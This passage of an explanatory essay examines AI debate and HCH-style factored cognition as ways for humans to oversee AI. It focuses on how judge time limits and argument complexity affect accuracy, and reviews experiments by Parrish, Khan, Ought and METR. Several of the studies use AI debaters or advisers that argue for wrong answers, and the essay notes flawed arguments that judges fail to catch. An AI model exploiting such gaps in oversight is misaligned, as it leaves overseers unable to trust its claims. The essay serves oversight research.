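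Judges didn't spend most of the extra time reading either. Sessions in that study averaged about 1,000 words, which takes four minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so judges could have read a typical transcript within the earlier experiment's five-minute limit. Having no limit may have helped by giving them time to think of a good question and wait for the answer.

Khan and colleagues also hid the story, but they used AI debaters. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Debates ran for three rounds, with at most 900 words in total. The researchers selected the 21 human judges from a group of 30 for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. The judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. People who saw only the question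 and the two answers scored 60%.

These judges seem to have worked slowly. They spent over a thousand hours on judgments, and if that covers all 6,476 in the study, each took about nine minutes on average, although a 900-word transcript takes less than four minutes to read. In the 90-second study, the median judge spent less time on the debate than a full-length one takes to read.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 instead of stories. The judges were 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. Each judge marked a claim true or false, went through three rounds of debate between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then answered again. Judges could question either debater, and sessions averaged about 11 minutes. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser that was wrong half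 the time, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Most of debate's lead over the single adviser came from the judges who accepted the consensus. Their final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate, mainly because the adviser talked many of them out of correct answers. For the sceptics, the difference was under five points and not statistically significant.

A gain of seven points in 11 minutes is unimpressive compared with the four to ten points that judges in the 90-second study gained from a few quotes. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison. Also, people in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment gained about 16 points on unfamiliar scientific claims, from a lower starting point. But more time, more rounds and a chance to ask questions evidently don't guarantee a large improvement.

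The larger successes came when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Khan and colleagues found no improvement on general-knowledge questions when GPT-4 argued before a weaker model, Claude 2, with nothing hidden from the judge. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk reviewing this research, a DeepMind team also got no positive results when a weak language model judged debates on exam questions with no hidden text. Human judges might do better than these models, but hiding the text seems important to debate's success.

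The table sets out how the conditions differed.

| Study | Judge's time | Exchange | Judge could read | Judges | Debaters or helper | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single turn | 90-second limit | One argument each | Whole story | Online workers, paid per question | Freelance writers | 68–72%; quotes alone 72–74% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Five-minute limit per judgment | Argument and rebuttal | Whole story | Selected freelancers, fined for errors | Freelance writers | No significant difference from quotes alone |
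| Bowman and colleagues | Five-minute limit | Free chat | Whole story | Hourly pay, no accuracy bonus | One AI assistant | 77%; unaided 49% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | No limit, small penalty per extra round | 2.7 rounds on average, with questions | Quotes only | Months of practice, leaderboard | Mostly trained student debaters | 84%; one adviser 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | Roughly nine minutes used | Three rounds | Quotes only | Screened for agreement and explanations | GPT-4-Turbo, selected for persuasiveness | 88%; one adviser 78% |
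| Rahman and colleagues | About 11 minutes used | Three rounds, with questions | Arguments with cited sources | Recruited for their views on COVID-19 | GPT-4o | 70%; before debate 63% |

Judges in the two most successful debate studies had more time, longer exchanges, more practice and probably stronger debaters than the judges of 2022, and they had no story to search. Any of these differences could have produced the improvement. The later researchers also chose their questions more strictly, keeping only those that every untimed reader had answered correctly.

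The measure of success also changed. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the quotes. The later work on story debates tested whether two opponents are better than one adviser who may be lying, which is an easier test to pass. If Khan and colleagues had given their human judges quotes without arguments, debate might have shown no advantage there either. Their result with the GPT-4-Turbo judge suggests this, but they didn't test quotes alone with people.

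Comparisons within a single study are easier to interpret. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* repeated its experiment with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, again with no time limit. Judges were then right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser, so debate lost its advantage. Unlimited time did not make up for GPT-4's weaker debating. It supplied about a third as much new quoted text per round as the human debaters, and judges rated it much worse at answering its opponent.

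Khan and colleagues tested two of the other differences. Their human judges were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters or just read a finished transcript, which is some evidence against Bowman's hope that a judge with some influence over the debate would do better. Their AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and extra rounds didn't help. Human accuracy with finished transcripts stayed between 86% and 92% across several rounds of testing, which included arguments of about 100 words and of more than 300.

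None of the four later studies reports varying the time limit while keeping the kind of judge and debate the same. The only such comparison is in the pilot work for the 90-second study, which tested limits of two minutes at most.

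## What do schemes built from short-lived overseers assume about time?

Some researchers hope that overseers won't need much longer time limits, though nobody has measured how much a debate judge would gain from one. They assume that a very large number of overseers, each spending a few minutes on a small piece of a problem, can replace one person thinking for years. If they are right, a short time limit restricts the size of the step each overseer has to grasp without restricting the size of the argument the overseers can check together.

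### Hugh and his copies

The best-known scheme of this kind is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) defines it using a man, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So when Hugh asks it something, he is in effect asking a copy of himself, who can ask another copy, and so on.

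Christiano considers HCH the best way he has found to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, although he says it has plenty of problems. Nobody can copy Hugh, so a real version would need an AI system that predicts what a person would say after consulting that same system. That version could not be more capable than the predictor inside it, and Christiano doesn't know whether it would be as capable.

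Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's post, gives an example from mathematics. Hugh can't prove a conjecture, but he sees that he could with three smaller results, so he asks the machine for each of them. The copy of Hugh who receives the first finds that he in turn needs three smaller results. Eventually the copies reach something that one of them can prove directly, and they pass the answers back up. Each copy only has to see how to split his own piece and put the answers together, so none has to understand the whole proof.

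The questions have to get smaller as they pass from one copy of Hugh to the next. If Hugh passes on every question unchanged, the tower of copies has no end and no copy does any work. Christiano also accepts that the definition doesn't determine HCH's answer in such cases, because any reply that persuaded every Hugh to repeat it would satisfy the definition.

The definition doesn't mention time. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, treats HCH as a family of schemes with two settings, the person *h* and the time *t* that each copy has to think. A copy's clock stops while he waits for an answer. A copy with one hour can therefore receive an answer that took other copies a million hours to produce.

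A small *t* makes training data easier to collect. To train an AI system to imitate one of the copies, researchers need many examples of a person working for the full time *t*. They can record thousands of people for ten minutes each, but not for ten years.

*Factored cognition* means solving a large problem by splitting it into small pieces among people who each see little of the whole. Time-limited HCH depends on a strong version of it, in which many short stretches of thought can do the work of any long one, provided each is longer than some minimum *t*.

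A third commenter, cousin_it, asked Christiano what such a tree could achieve if it had ten levels and each person had one day and ten questions. Christiano answered that it depends on the person, but that the tree might "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could refer to long documents without copying them out. He added that most people were less optimistic. This tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days of thought, or three million years, but cousin_it's doubt was about the one-day limit, which is too short even for someone to become fluent in calculus.

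### Why there might be a minimum time

Some simple arithmetic shows how a minimum could arise. Suppose an overseer needs four minutes to read and understand a question. Each sub-question takes her another two minutes, which covers writing it and taking in the answer. With *t* minutes, she can ask

n = (t − 4) / 2

sub-questions, rounded down. If every overseer does the same, a tree that goes five levels below the first overseer has n⁵ end points, where somebody answers a small question directly.

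| Time per overseer | Sub-questions she can ask | End points five levels down |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0 | No tree |
| 6 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| 8 minutes | 2 | 32 |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 243 |
| 12 minutes | 4 | 1,024 |

An overseer with ten minutes can ask several questions, so she can head a large tree of people. With six minutes she can ask only one, so the tree becomes a chain in which each person hands the problem to the next. With four minutes she only has time to read the question.

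Eight minutes is nearly as good as ten, because extra levels make up for the shorter limit. A tree of eight-minute overseers needs eight levels to reach at least 243 end points, while a tree of ten-minute overseers needs five. If every overseer uses her full time, the total work rises only from about 61 hours to 68. Eight minutes is the minimum here because it is the shortest time that lets an overseer split a question in two. A tree of six-minute overseers has only one end point, no matter how many levels it has.

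If oversight worked like this, a time limit would be a poor way to adjust argument complexity. Changing the limit between eight and twelve minutes would change how deep the tree has to be, while cutting it from eight minutes to six would make the scheme useless for any problem that needs splitting.

The jump is this sharp because every question in the example takes the same amount of time. If some questions took two minutes to read and others took six, some overseers with a six-minute limit would still be able to split their questions, and the tree would get worse more gradually as the limit fell.

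The example also assumes, most importantly, that reading never takes more than four minutes, however hard the original problem is. If questions near the top of the tree need an hour of background reading, the minimum useful time is more than an hour. And if harder problems always contain questions that take longer to understand, no fixed *t* is enough for all of them. A minimum useful time therefore exists only if there is an upper limit on how long it takes to understand a question and divide it.

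The overseers in the example also know immediately how to split a question, and they never make mistakes. If each of the 364 overseers in the ten-minute tree is right 99% of the time and a single error spoils the result, the chance of a correct final answer is under 3%. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's plans, lists this among the problems to solve, under the name *reliability amplification*. The aim is to combine answerers who are right perhaps 80% of the time into a group that is almost always right. A simple first step is to take a majority vote, which is right 94% of the time with five such people if their mistakes are independent. Voting doesn't help if all five misread an ambiguous question in the same way.

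### Ninety seconds on a reading test

The research non-profit Ought (2018) tested short time budgets with human participants. In seven one-hour online sessions, seven to ten people from OpenAI and other AI organisations worked together to answer questions. All but one session used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Each participant saw one question at a time in a workspace and could answer it or split it into sub-questions for other people. Most sessions had a limit of 90 seconds per workspace, the same limit that Parrish and colleagues later gave their debate judges.

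The groups solved only a few of the questions they tried. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least an hour or two when the group split it up, so the sessions usually ended before the group could finish. Ought thought that the participants could have solved many or all of the questions with more total time. A slowdown of about twelve times makes HCH hard to test with ten people in one evening, though it is no objection to HCH itself, which assumes unlimited copies.

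Ought also decided the time limit was the wrong tool. The 90-second limit forced people to split the work, but the "frantic action" it caused may have made the problems harder than necessary. Ought planned to limit text instead, for instance to 400 characters going into and out of each workspace. This judgement was an impression from a handful of sessions, and Ought didn't compare the two kinds of limit on the same questions. Still, if hurry creates difficulties that the argument doesn't contain, a judge under time pressure doesn't accurately model a calm judge with a harder argument.

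### Ten minutes and a stranger's notes

In a second experiment that year, the relay game, programmers took turns on problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematics and code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then left the work to the next player. Ought reports that 98 people signed up, made 281 attempts on 40 problems, and solved four of them.

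The ten per cent success rate is less bad than it sounds, because many of the attempts ended when there were no more players. The attempts took 47 hours in total, or about 70 minutes per problem, and a player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for problems like these. Some players couldn't have solved the problems alone in any amount of time, so it is hard to tell which failures came from dividing the work.

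One player's later account of the ten minutes is more informative than the score. For this player, whether the time was enough depended on what the previous player had left. The player recalled opening documents of up to ten pages with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading the problem and what others had tried. In terms of the arithmetic above, reading time had grown to fill all of *t*. The same player made good progress when the notes described a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which didn't require understanding the whole problem.

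Players learned to spend part of a turn preparing the work for the next person by listing the next steps and writing tests for finished pieces. They usually needed several attempts before they stopped trying to make as much progress as possible themselves.

The longest chain had 41 players, and its code still had a mistake in one line at the end. None of the players found it in ten minutes. The code unintentionally resembled an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can locate.

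### Judging one step at a time

In 2019, Ought switched from asking people to solve problems in pieces to asking them to check answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the design. A judge has to answer a question about a music review but may read at most 650 characters (about 110 words). Two experts have read the whole review. One is honest, and the other tries to convince the judge of a plausible wrong answer. The judge can ask them up to six questions. The experts again give competing answers to each question, and a new judge chooses between them in the same way, until some judge can decide without asking anything.

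This is close to a debate in which a separate person judges every exchange, and it did not work reliably. In one extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions for more than two months without reaching a verdict. To get any results, Ought added a version in which the two experts agree to explore only one branch and concede the rest, much as an ordinary debate follows a single path. Ought had also hoped that players trying to win would discover good ways to question the experts. Most of the methods they found suited only this game and these music reviews, and Ought's own staff also found the task difficult.

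Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) reported the most careful test, which used film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a small argument for the claim from sub-claims, each supported by quotes. A second expert added quotes intended to undermine each step.

No judge was supposed to see the whole argument. One judge might see a single sub-claim, with about 200 characters of quotes on each side, and estimate how likely it was to be true. Another saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was to be true if all the sub-claims were true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covers 49 reviews and 2,722 judgments.

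People who saw a claim with no evidence were guessing. The method classified 69% of the claims correctly with the two-layer arguments and 65% with quotes attached directly to the main claim. Rejecting every claim would have classified 51% correctly. At the setting that gave 69%, the method accepted one of the 25 false claims but only 10 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose this setting after seeing the data, and other reasonable settings gave accuracies as low as 55%.

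Trees with two layers did not clearly do better than trees with one. This is a concern for factored cognition, which relies on deeper trees to handle harder questions, though Ought thought the two depths might be too similar to show a difference.

Judges disagreed widely about the same step, even though the arguments had only about one to five steps. The researchers examined nine false claims that had passed under one setting and found that eight contained steps that were still too complex. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The sub-claims were that the film made political statements about Chinese history, that it criticised Communism, that its reception was politically charged, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. These don't establish the claim, though together they seem to, because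 none of them shows that the reviewer was excited about the politics. The reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotes and could not point out the gap.

### Limits on time and limits on context

The four experiments limited different things.

| Experiment | Time limit | What a person could see | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
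| Reading test, 2018 | Usually 90 seconds per workspace | One workspace of a larger tree | A few questions solved |
| Relay game, 2018 | Ten minutes per turn | All earlier notes and code | 4 of 40 problems solved |
| Music reviews, 2019 | Limit set in characters | 650 characters, plus up to six questions | Not reliable |
| Film reviews, 2020 | Limit set in characters | One step of an argument | At best 69% correct |

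A time limit caps how long an overseer can think, and a context limit caps how much of the problem she can see. They cause different mistakes, and more time does not fix a mistake caused by missing text. In the film experiment, one false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The quotes described "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer was insulting immature adults. Ought notes that in some cases like this, a 300-character quote would have cleared up confusion that a 200-character quote did not.

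In practice, the limit on time and the limit on how much an overseer may see affect each other. The relay players could see everything, but when the notes were long, they could read only part of it in ten minutes. An overseer who may see only 650 characters can read them all in half a minute, so a generous time limit makes less difference to her.

HCH with a fixed *t* gives each copy little time and no context beyond the question. The reading-test sessions imposed the same two limits, so we can't tell which one caused their failures. In the debate experiments on long stories, debate didn't help hurried judges who could open the story, but it did help judges who had plenty of time and couldn't open it, so a good helper may be able to make up for a lack of context.

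### What can't be handed over in a few minutes

Some understanding takes time to build. A student who reaches an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook has already solved dozens of easier ones and has a sense of which method will work. An overseer who hasn't done those earlier exercises can ask for every definition in fifteen minutes and still not know where to begin.

Supporters of HCH reply that the copies don't need intuition, because people can spread anything they can write down formally over many copies and apply it one step at a time. Intuition would then only reach the same conclusions faster, and speed doesn't matter in an imaginary tree with unlimited labour. This reply is good for mathematical proofs but less convincing for knowledge that people can't put into words, such as why a passage in a story sounds ironic. Ought ran into this problem with true claims that its judges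 rejected. In one case, a review praised a film by describing its heroine's miseries for a whole paragraph, without any sentence that clearly expressed approval. Ought expects larger trees to handle such passages, but hasn't shown that they do.

A related worry is that thirty minutes might fail where a week would succeed. A scientist who needs two days to learn what others have found out about a problem has three days left in a working week to add something. If she has only half an hour, she never finishes the background reading, and neither does anyone who comes after her. The reply is that she may not need all of that background. If a theory has to satisfy two conditions, one copy of her can keep track of the first and another copy the second. Both sides could accept the arithmetic of the tree and still disagree about how much one person has to know before she can contribute.

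Choosing good sub-questions may also be harder than answering them. People often find the right question only after working on several wrong ones, as when a writer abandons the first plan for an essay. To use invented numbers, suppose each answer improves an overseer's understanding of the problem by 10%, and that better understanding leads to better questions. After ten rounds, she understands 2.6 times as much as at the start. After a hundred, she understands nearly 14,000 times as much. A short time limit cuts off the later rounds, which add the most understanding. She could ask a fresh copy what to ask next, but she would first have to explain everything she has learned, which also takes time.

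Ordinary companies also provide some evidence that mental work is hard to divide, since they struggle to do it efficiently despite strong financial reasons to. When a business owner and a lawyer draw up a contract, the owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law. An owner who was also a lawyer would probably write a better contract, because explaining things to someone else is slow and incomplete. Defenders of HCH answer that employees have competing interests, while copies of one person share the same goals. A single AI model playing every part would also have to learn a complicated routine only once, whereas a company has to teach it to each new employee. These are real advantages, but copies would still have to explain things to each other, which is hard for the owner and the lawyer even though they aren't working against each other.

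### Bigger trees and remembered steps

Making an HCH tree larger helps only if each overseer has more than the minimum time, because overseers who can each ask just one question form a chain, however long. This limits the most common defence of HCH against the experiments, which is that they were tiny. The defence is fair about scale, since a tree that doubles a hundred times has about 10³⁰ end points and nobody should expect ten volunteers with an hour to match it. Ought itself described the 2018 sessions as exploratory and not as strong evidence either way.

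A tree can also reuse earlier work. Ought built a program that stored each step a person took and repeated it whenever the same situation came up. Its developer, Derek Elkins, tested it on the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. After he had worked through two small expressions by hand, the program could evaluate every other expression without him. So a few short human steps, stored and repeated, can carry out a computation of any length. But Elkins already knew the method he was teaching. For an open research question, someone first has to find the method, and it is unclear whether people who each have ten minutes can do that.

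Ought later moved on to language models. *Ought will host a factored cognition "Lab Meeting"* announces early progress on splitting up a more practical task, judging the quality of evidence from randomised controlled trials.

If failures in small groups prove little, the case for a minimum useful time has to rest on successes, and Ought's experiments produced few. The experiments also can't show where the minimum would be. Ought would have had to give people the same notes and task under several time limits, but in the experiments it reported, either the time limit was fixed or only the amount of text was limited.

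## How could one tell whether a shorter limit acts like a harder argument?

Judges would almost certainly be less accurate on the same debate under a very short time limit, and harder arguments lower accuracy too. To learn whether a shorter limit can substitute for a harder argument, a researcher would have to measure how accuracy grows as judges get more time, and check whether it grows in the same way on easy and hard arguments.

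### How accuracy grows with time

Psychologists have measured this growth for decades, mostly on judgments that take no more than a few seconds. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes the link between quick decisions and mistakes as nearly inescapable, in insects as well as in people. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* describes one common way to measure it, the response-signal technique. A participant looks at something on a screen, waits for a tone, and then has about 0.3 seconds to answer. The experimenters usually discard answers that come too early or too late. By varying when the tone sounds, they measure her accuracy at many different moments. The resulting plot of accuracy against time is called a *speed–accuracy curve*.

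The usual formula for the curve, credited to the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, is

d′(t) = λ(1 − e^(−β(t − δ))) for t > δ, and 0 before that.

Here t is the time the judge takes to answer, and d′ is how well she tells true from false. The delay δ is the time before she knows anything useful. After that, d′ rises at a rate set by β, quickly at first and then more slowly, until it levels off at the *ceiling* λ, which more time does not raise. When Maria checks her restaurant bill, the delay is the time she takes to find the first line, the rate depends on how fast she gets through the lines, and the ceiling depends on whether she understands the voucher and the service charge.

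Psychologists use d′ because a percentage reflects both how able a judge is and how trusting. Suppose one judge accepts 69% of sound arguments and 31% of flawed ones, while a more trusting judge accepts 93% of the sound ones and 69% of the flawed ones. A judge's d′ is the first percentage minus the second, after each is converted to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. That gives 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 for the first judge and about 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 for the second, so they are equally good at telling sound arguments from flawed ones.

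In a debate, the judge compares two answers instead of accepting or rejecting one. Her impression of each answer is partly noise, and the difference between two noisy impressions is √2 times as noisy as either. Her chance of picking the right answer is therefore Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. A d′ of 0 gives 50% accuracy, a d′ of 1 gives 76%, and a d′ of 2 gives 92%.

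A time limit changes t, and if it only stops the judge earlier, it leaves λ, β and δ unchanged. Argument complexity may lower β, λ, or both. A shorter limit can substitute for a more complex argument only where λ stays the same, because then the harder argument takes longer to judge, but a judge with enough time eventually does just as well on it.

### Two arguments that look alike after a minute

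The table gives a judge's accuracy on three imaginary arguments. Argument A has a ceiling of 2 and a rate of 0.01 per second. Argument B has a ceiling of 1 and a rate of 0.0388 per second. Argument C has the same ceiling as A but half the rate.

| Time after the delay | A (λ = 2, β = 0.01) | B (λ = 1, β = 0.0388) | C (λ = 2, β = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 69% | 58% |
| 60 seconds | 74% | 74% | 64% |
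| 120 seconds | 84% | 76% | 74% |
| 300 seconds | 91% | 76% | 86% |
| 600 seconds | 92% | 76% | 91% |

After 60 seconds, judges have a d′ of about 0.90, or 74% correct, on both A and B. A one-minute test could not distinguish the two arguments, and a thirty-second test would make B seem easier. After ten minutes, judges are right 92% of the time on A and 76% on B. B might have a main point that is quick to grasp but depend on a concept the judge has never met.

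Argument C is hard in the way experimenters hope for. Judges do as well on C in two minutes as on A in one, and as well on C in ten minutes as on A in five. An experimenter who knew that C takes twice as long could predict judges' accuracy on C from tests on A alone.

She could also find a time limit that makes A look like B. Judges reach 76% on A after about 69 seconds, which is the score that unhurried judges get on B. But a matching limit exists for any score between 50% and 92%, because accuracy on A passes through that whole range as judges get more time. A match at one point is therefore no evidence that the limit imitates the harder argument. Relying on the match could also lead her to recommend more time for B, which wouldn't help. Doubling the time would raise the hurried judges of A from 76% to 86%, but accuracy on B would stay the same without an explanation of the unfamiliar concept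 or a different judge.

Short limits are especially uninformative because early performance depends almost entirely on the product of λ and β. If A's ceiling were halved and its rate doubled, judges would score 59% after 20 seconds instead of 60%.

### The experiment that would decide

The experimenters would need to test several time limits at each of several levels of complexity. They might use limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes and three levels of complexity, and test each combination with and without the debate, for a total of 30 groups of judgments.

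Researchers should set the levels of complexity by counting something in the arguments before any judge sees them, so that the levels don't depend on how long judges take. For one set of questions, they could write versions of the argument with three, six and twelve steps. For another, they could keep the number of steps constant and increase how many earlier results the judge has to remember at once. It makes sense to keep these sets separate, because extra steps might only slow a judge down, whereas having too much to remember might make her lose track however long she has. The versions should also be about equally long, so that the harder ones don't take more time just because they have more words.

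The experimenters would then plot a curve for each level and stretch the time axis of one until it fits another as closely as possible. *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*, a study of how people process sentences, provides a convenient unit: the time 1/β + δ, when a person reaches about 63% of her ceiling. Without the delay δ, this is 100 seconds for A, 200 for C and 26 for B. After one unit, judges are right 81% of the time on both A and C, and the rest of the two curves also match. On B they are right only 67% of the time, and no stretching of the time axis will make its curve fit the others.

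The experimenters should stretch only the time axis. If they also divided each curve by its own ceiling, all curves that follow the formula would coincide, and the test could never fail.

The reading delay needs separate treatment. Suppose judges take 40 seconds to read argument A and 60 seconds to read C. A five-minute limit on C leaves 240 seconds after reading, which is equivalent to 120 seconds on A, so the matching limit for A is 160 seconds. Halving the five minutes would give 150. The error is small in this case, but it would matter a lot with a 90-second limit, because judges might spend most of that time reading.

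None of this requires the formula to be exactly right, because the experimenters can stretch and compare the measured curves directly, whatever their shape. The formula comes from tasks that are much quicker than judging a debate, and it may not fit debates as well. Someone reading a debate may learn nothing for two minutes and then reach a quote that settles the question.

### Making sure the limit matters

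*Bayesian adaptive model estimation to solve the speed accuracy tradeoff problem* points out that people under no time pressure tend to answer once they feel confident, so experimenters never see the rising part of the curve. In a debate experiment, this can create a false ceiling. If every judge of argument A gave up after a minute, accuracy would level off at 74% under all the longer limits, close to the true ceiling of 76% on B. The experimenters might conclude that A was too hard for their judges, when the judges were only bored or badly paid. This is a realistic danger, because most judges in Parrish and colleagues' 90-second study stopped early.

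The experimenters have to assign the time limits at random and keep judges working until the time is up, perhaps by refusing answers before then. If judges chose how long to spend, they would answer easy questions quickly and puzzle over hard ones, so the slow answers could easily be less accurate even if extra time always helped. The experimenters should also record how many judges still want more time at the end.

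Experimenters would also have to decide whether to tell judges the limit in advance. In the response-signal technique, the participant doesn't know when the tone will come, so she can't adapt her approach to the deadline. A judge who knows she has one minute might read only the quotes, while a judge who knows she has ten would start at the beginning. The points on the curve would then come from different ways of judging, which alone might keep the curves for easy and hard arguments from coinciding. But overseers doing real work usually know their deadlines, so an experiment with surprise deadlines would measure something less useful. Running some sessions each way would show how much difference advance notice makes.

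Average accuracy can also rise smoothly with the time limit when each judge's understanding comes in a single jump. Suppose each judge either finds the flaw and answers correctly or misses it and guesses. With a longer limit, more judges find the flaw, so the average rises gradually. *The Dynamics of Cognition and Action* (1988) introduced a method for estimating how much partial information people have at each moment, which can help separate gradual learning from sudden learning. The difference matters to an overseer because a judge who either knows or guesses can say which verdicts to ignore, while one who half understands everything may not be able to.

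Averaging over people can mislead in a similar way. If an argument is completely beyond half of the judges and the other half do as well as they would on A, the group will level off at 71%. That doesn't mean every judge has a low ceiling on this argument, and the obvious remedy is to choose the judges more carefully. Psychologists often fit a separate curve to each participant for this reason, as *Poor readers' retrieval mechanism* does. A debate judge who needs ten minutes per verdict supplies far fewer data points than someone reacting to tones, so experimenters may have to compare small groups of similar judges instead.

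The experiment would be expensive but possible. Two minutes after the delay, the gap between A and B is eight points, and experimenters would need about 390 judgments of each argument to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. After ten minutes the gap is 16 points, and about 80 judgments of each would be enough. Both options take about 26 hours of judging, so the longer limit takes no more judging time and shows the ceiling more clearly. With 200 judgments in each of the 30 groups, the whole experiment would take 6,000 judgments and about 620 hours if judges used all their time, which would still make it smaller than Khan and colleagues' study.

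### Why one limit can't show how much debate helps

Even if judges were exactly as accurate under a short limit as they are with harder arguments, the short limit might not predict the debate advantage, the quantity that matters most to people developing debate. With very little time, a judge can't read the arguments, so they can't help her. If she has plenty of time and access to the same evidence as the debaters, she can work out the answer alone, so the arguments add little. The advantage is therefore close to zero when the limit is very short or very long, and largest somewhere in between.

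Suppose a judge has a long story and a question about it. Without a debate, she starts learning immediately, at a rate of 0.1 per minute. With a debate, she spends a minute and a half reading the arguments before she learns anything, and then learns four times as fast. Her ceiling is 2.5 in both cases.

| Time limit | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate | Debate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
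| 1 minute | 57% | 50% | −7 points |
| 2 minutes | 63% | 63% | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 76% | 91% | +15 points |
| 10 minutes | 87% | 96% | +9 points |
| 20 minutes | 94% | 96% | +2 points |
| 40 minutes | 96% | 96% | 0 |

In this invented example, the same debate seems harmful, very helpful or useless depending on the limit. A sensible judge with one minute would ignore the arguments and so lose nothing, rather than seven points. Parrish and colleagues tried only limits of 60 to 120 seconds in their pilot. An experimenter who did the same here would see no benefit from debate and might reasonably conclude that the limit hardly mattered.

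If debate raises the highest accuracy a judge can reach, its advantage remains even when the time limit is long. For example, if a judge never gets past 76% alone but would reach 92% with a debate, the 16-point gap remains however much time she has. Supporters of debate are mainly interested in this case, because they want a method for questions that people can't settle alone in any amount of time. Experiments that don't let the judge open the story create this case artificially. If the judge could read the whole story with another fifteen minutes, the experiment can show at most that debate saves time.

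Every combination of time limit and complexity also needs its own test without a debate, because harder arguments could slow judges down by different amounts with and without one. Suppose a harder version of the question in the table doubles the time a judge needs when working alone but quadruples the time she needs with a debate, because its arguments are more tangled. Each curve would pass the stretching test separately. But after ten minutes on the harder version, she would be right 76% of the time alone and 72% of the time with the debate. Five minutes on the easy version also gives 76% alone, so an experimenter who used it as a substitute would have predicted that the debate would raise her accuracy by 15 points, when it would actually lower it by four.

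### Time needed as a measure of difficulty

Counting the steps in an argument is a crude way to grade its complexity. One could instead measure how long the argument takes people who are not being tested. METR, a research non-profit, grades tasks for AI systems in roughly this way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the *time horizon*. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing.

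METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon is "a measure of the difficulty of a task". People often mistake it for the time an AI system can work by itself, but METR says that AI systems usually finish several times faster than people. METR times people working as fast as they can in order to measure how difficult the task is, whereas a debate judge's time limit is meant to weaken the judge.

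Grading tasks by how long people need is not circular here, because the systems being tested are AIs. They could turn out to find two-hour tasks no harder than ten-minute ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how hard each task was for the AI systems and compared that with the human time. Overall, longer tasks were clearly harder, but difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is thus a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

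Debate researchers could run the same check by timing one group of unhurried judges on each argument, testing a second group under various time limits, and plotting the second group's accuracy against the first group's times. If accuracy stayed flat over some range of times, the time an argument needed would be a poor guide to its difficulty in that range. The results may not carry over to other kinds of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian mention earlier work in which the time tasks took humans was only weakly related to AI success on video-understanding tasks and on a broad range of economically useful ones.

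Tasks that take people equally long can also differ greatly in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Its horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, so a 50% chance of success described the group as a whole better than it described most of the individual tasks. The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and revised some of the old ones, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

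METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times. Tracking down a fault in a complex system may be a long task, because each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. An argument made of many separate facts to look up might take an hour to check and still be simple in this sense. A judge with half an hour could check half of the facts, so shortening the limit would have much the same effect as lengthening the list.

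Long tasks are also difficult to grade. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has now added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which AI systems score philosophical arguments. AI systems did worse than people on that task, even though they have kept improving rapidly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. So a horizon measured on software would be a poor guide to how well an AI system judges arguments.

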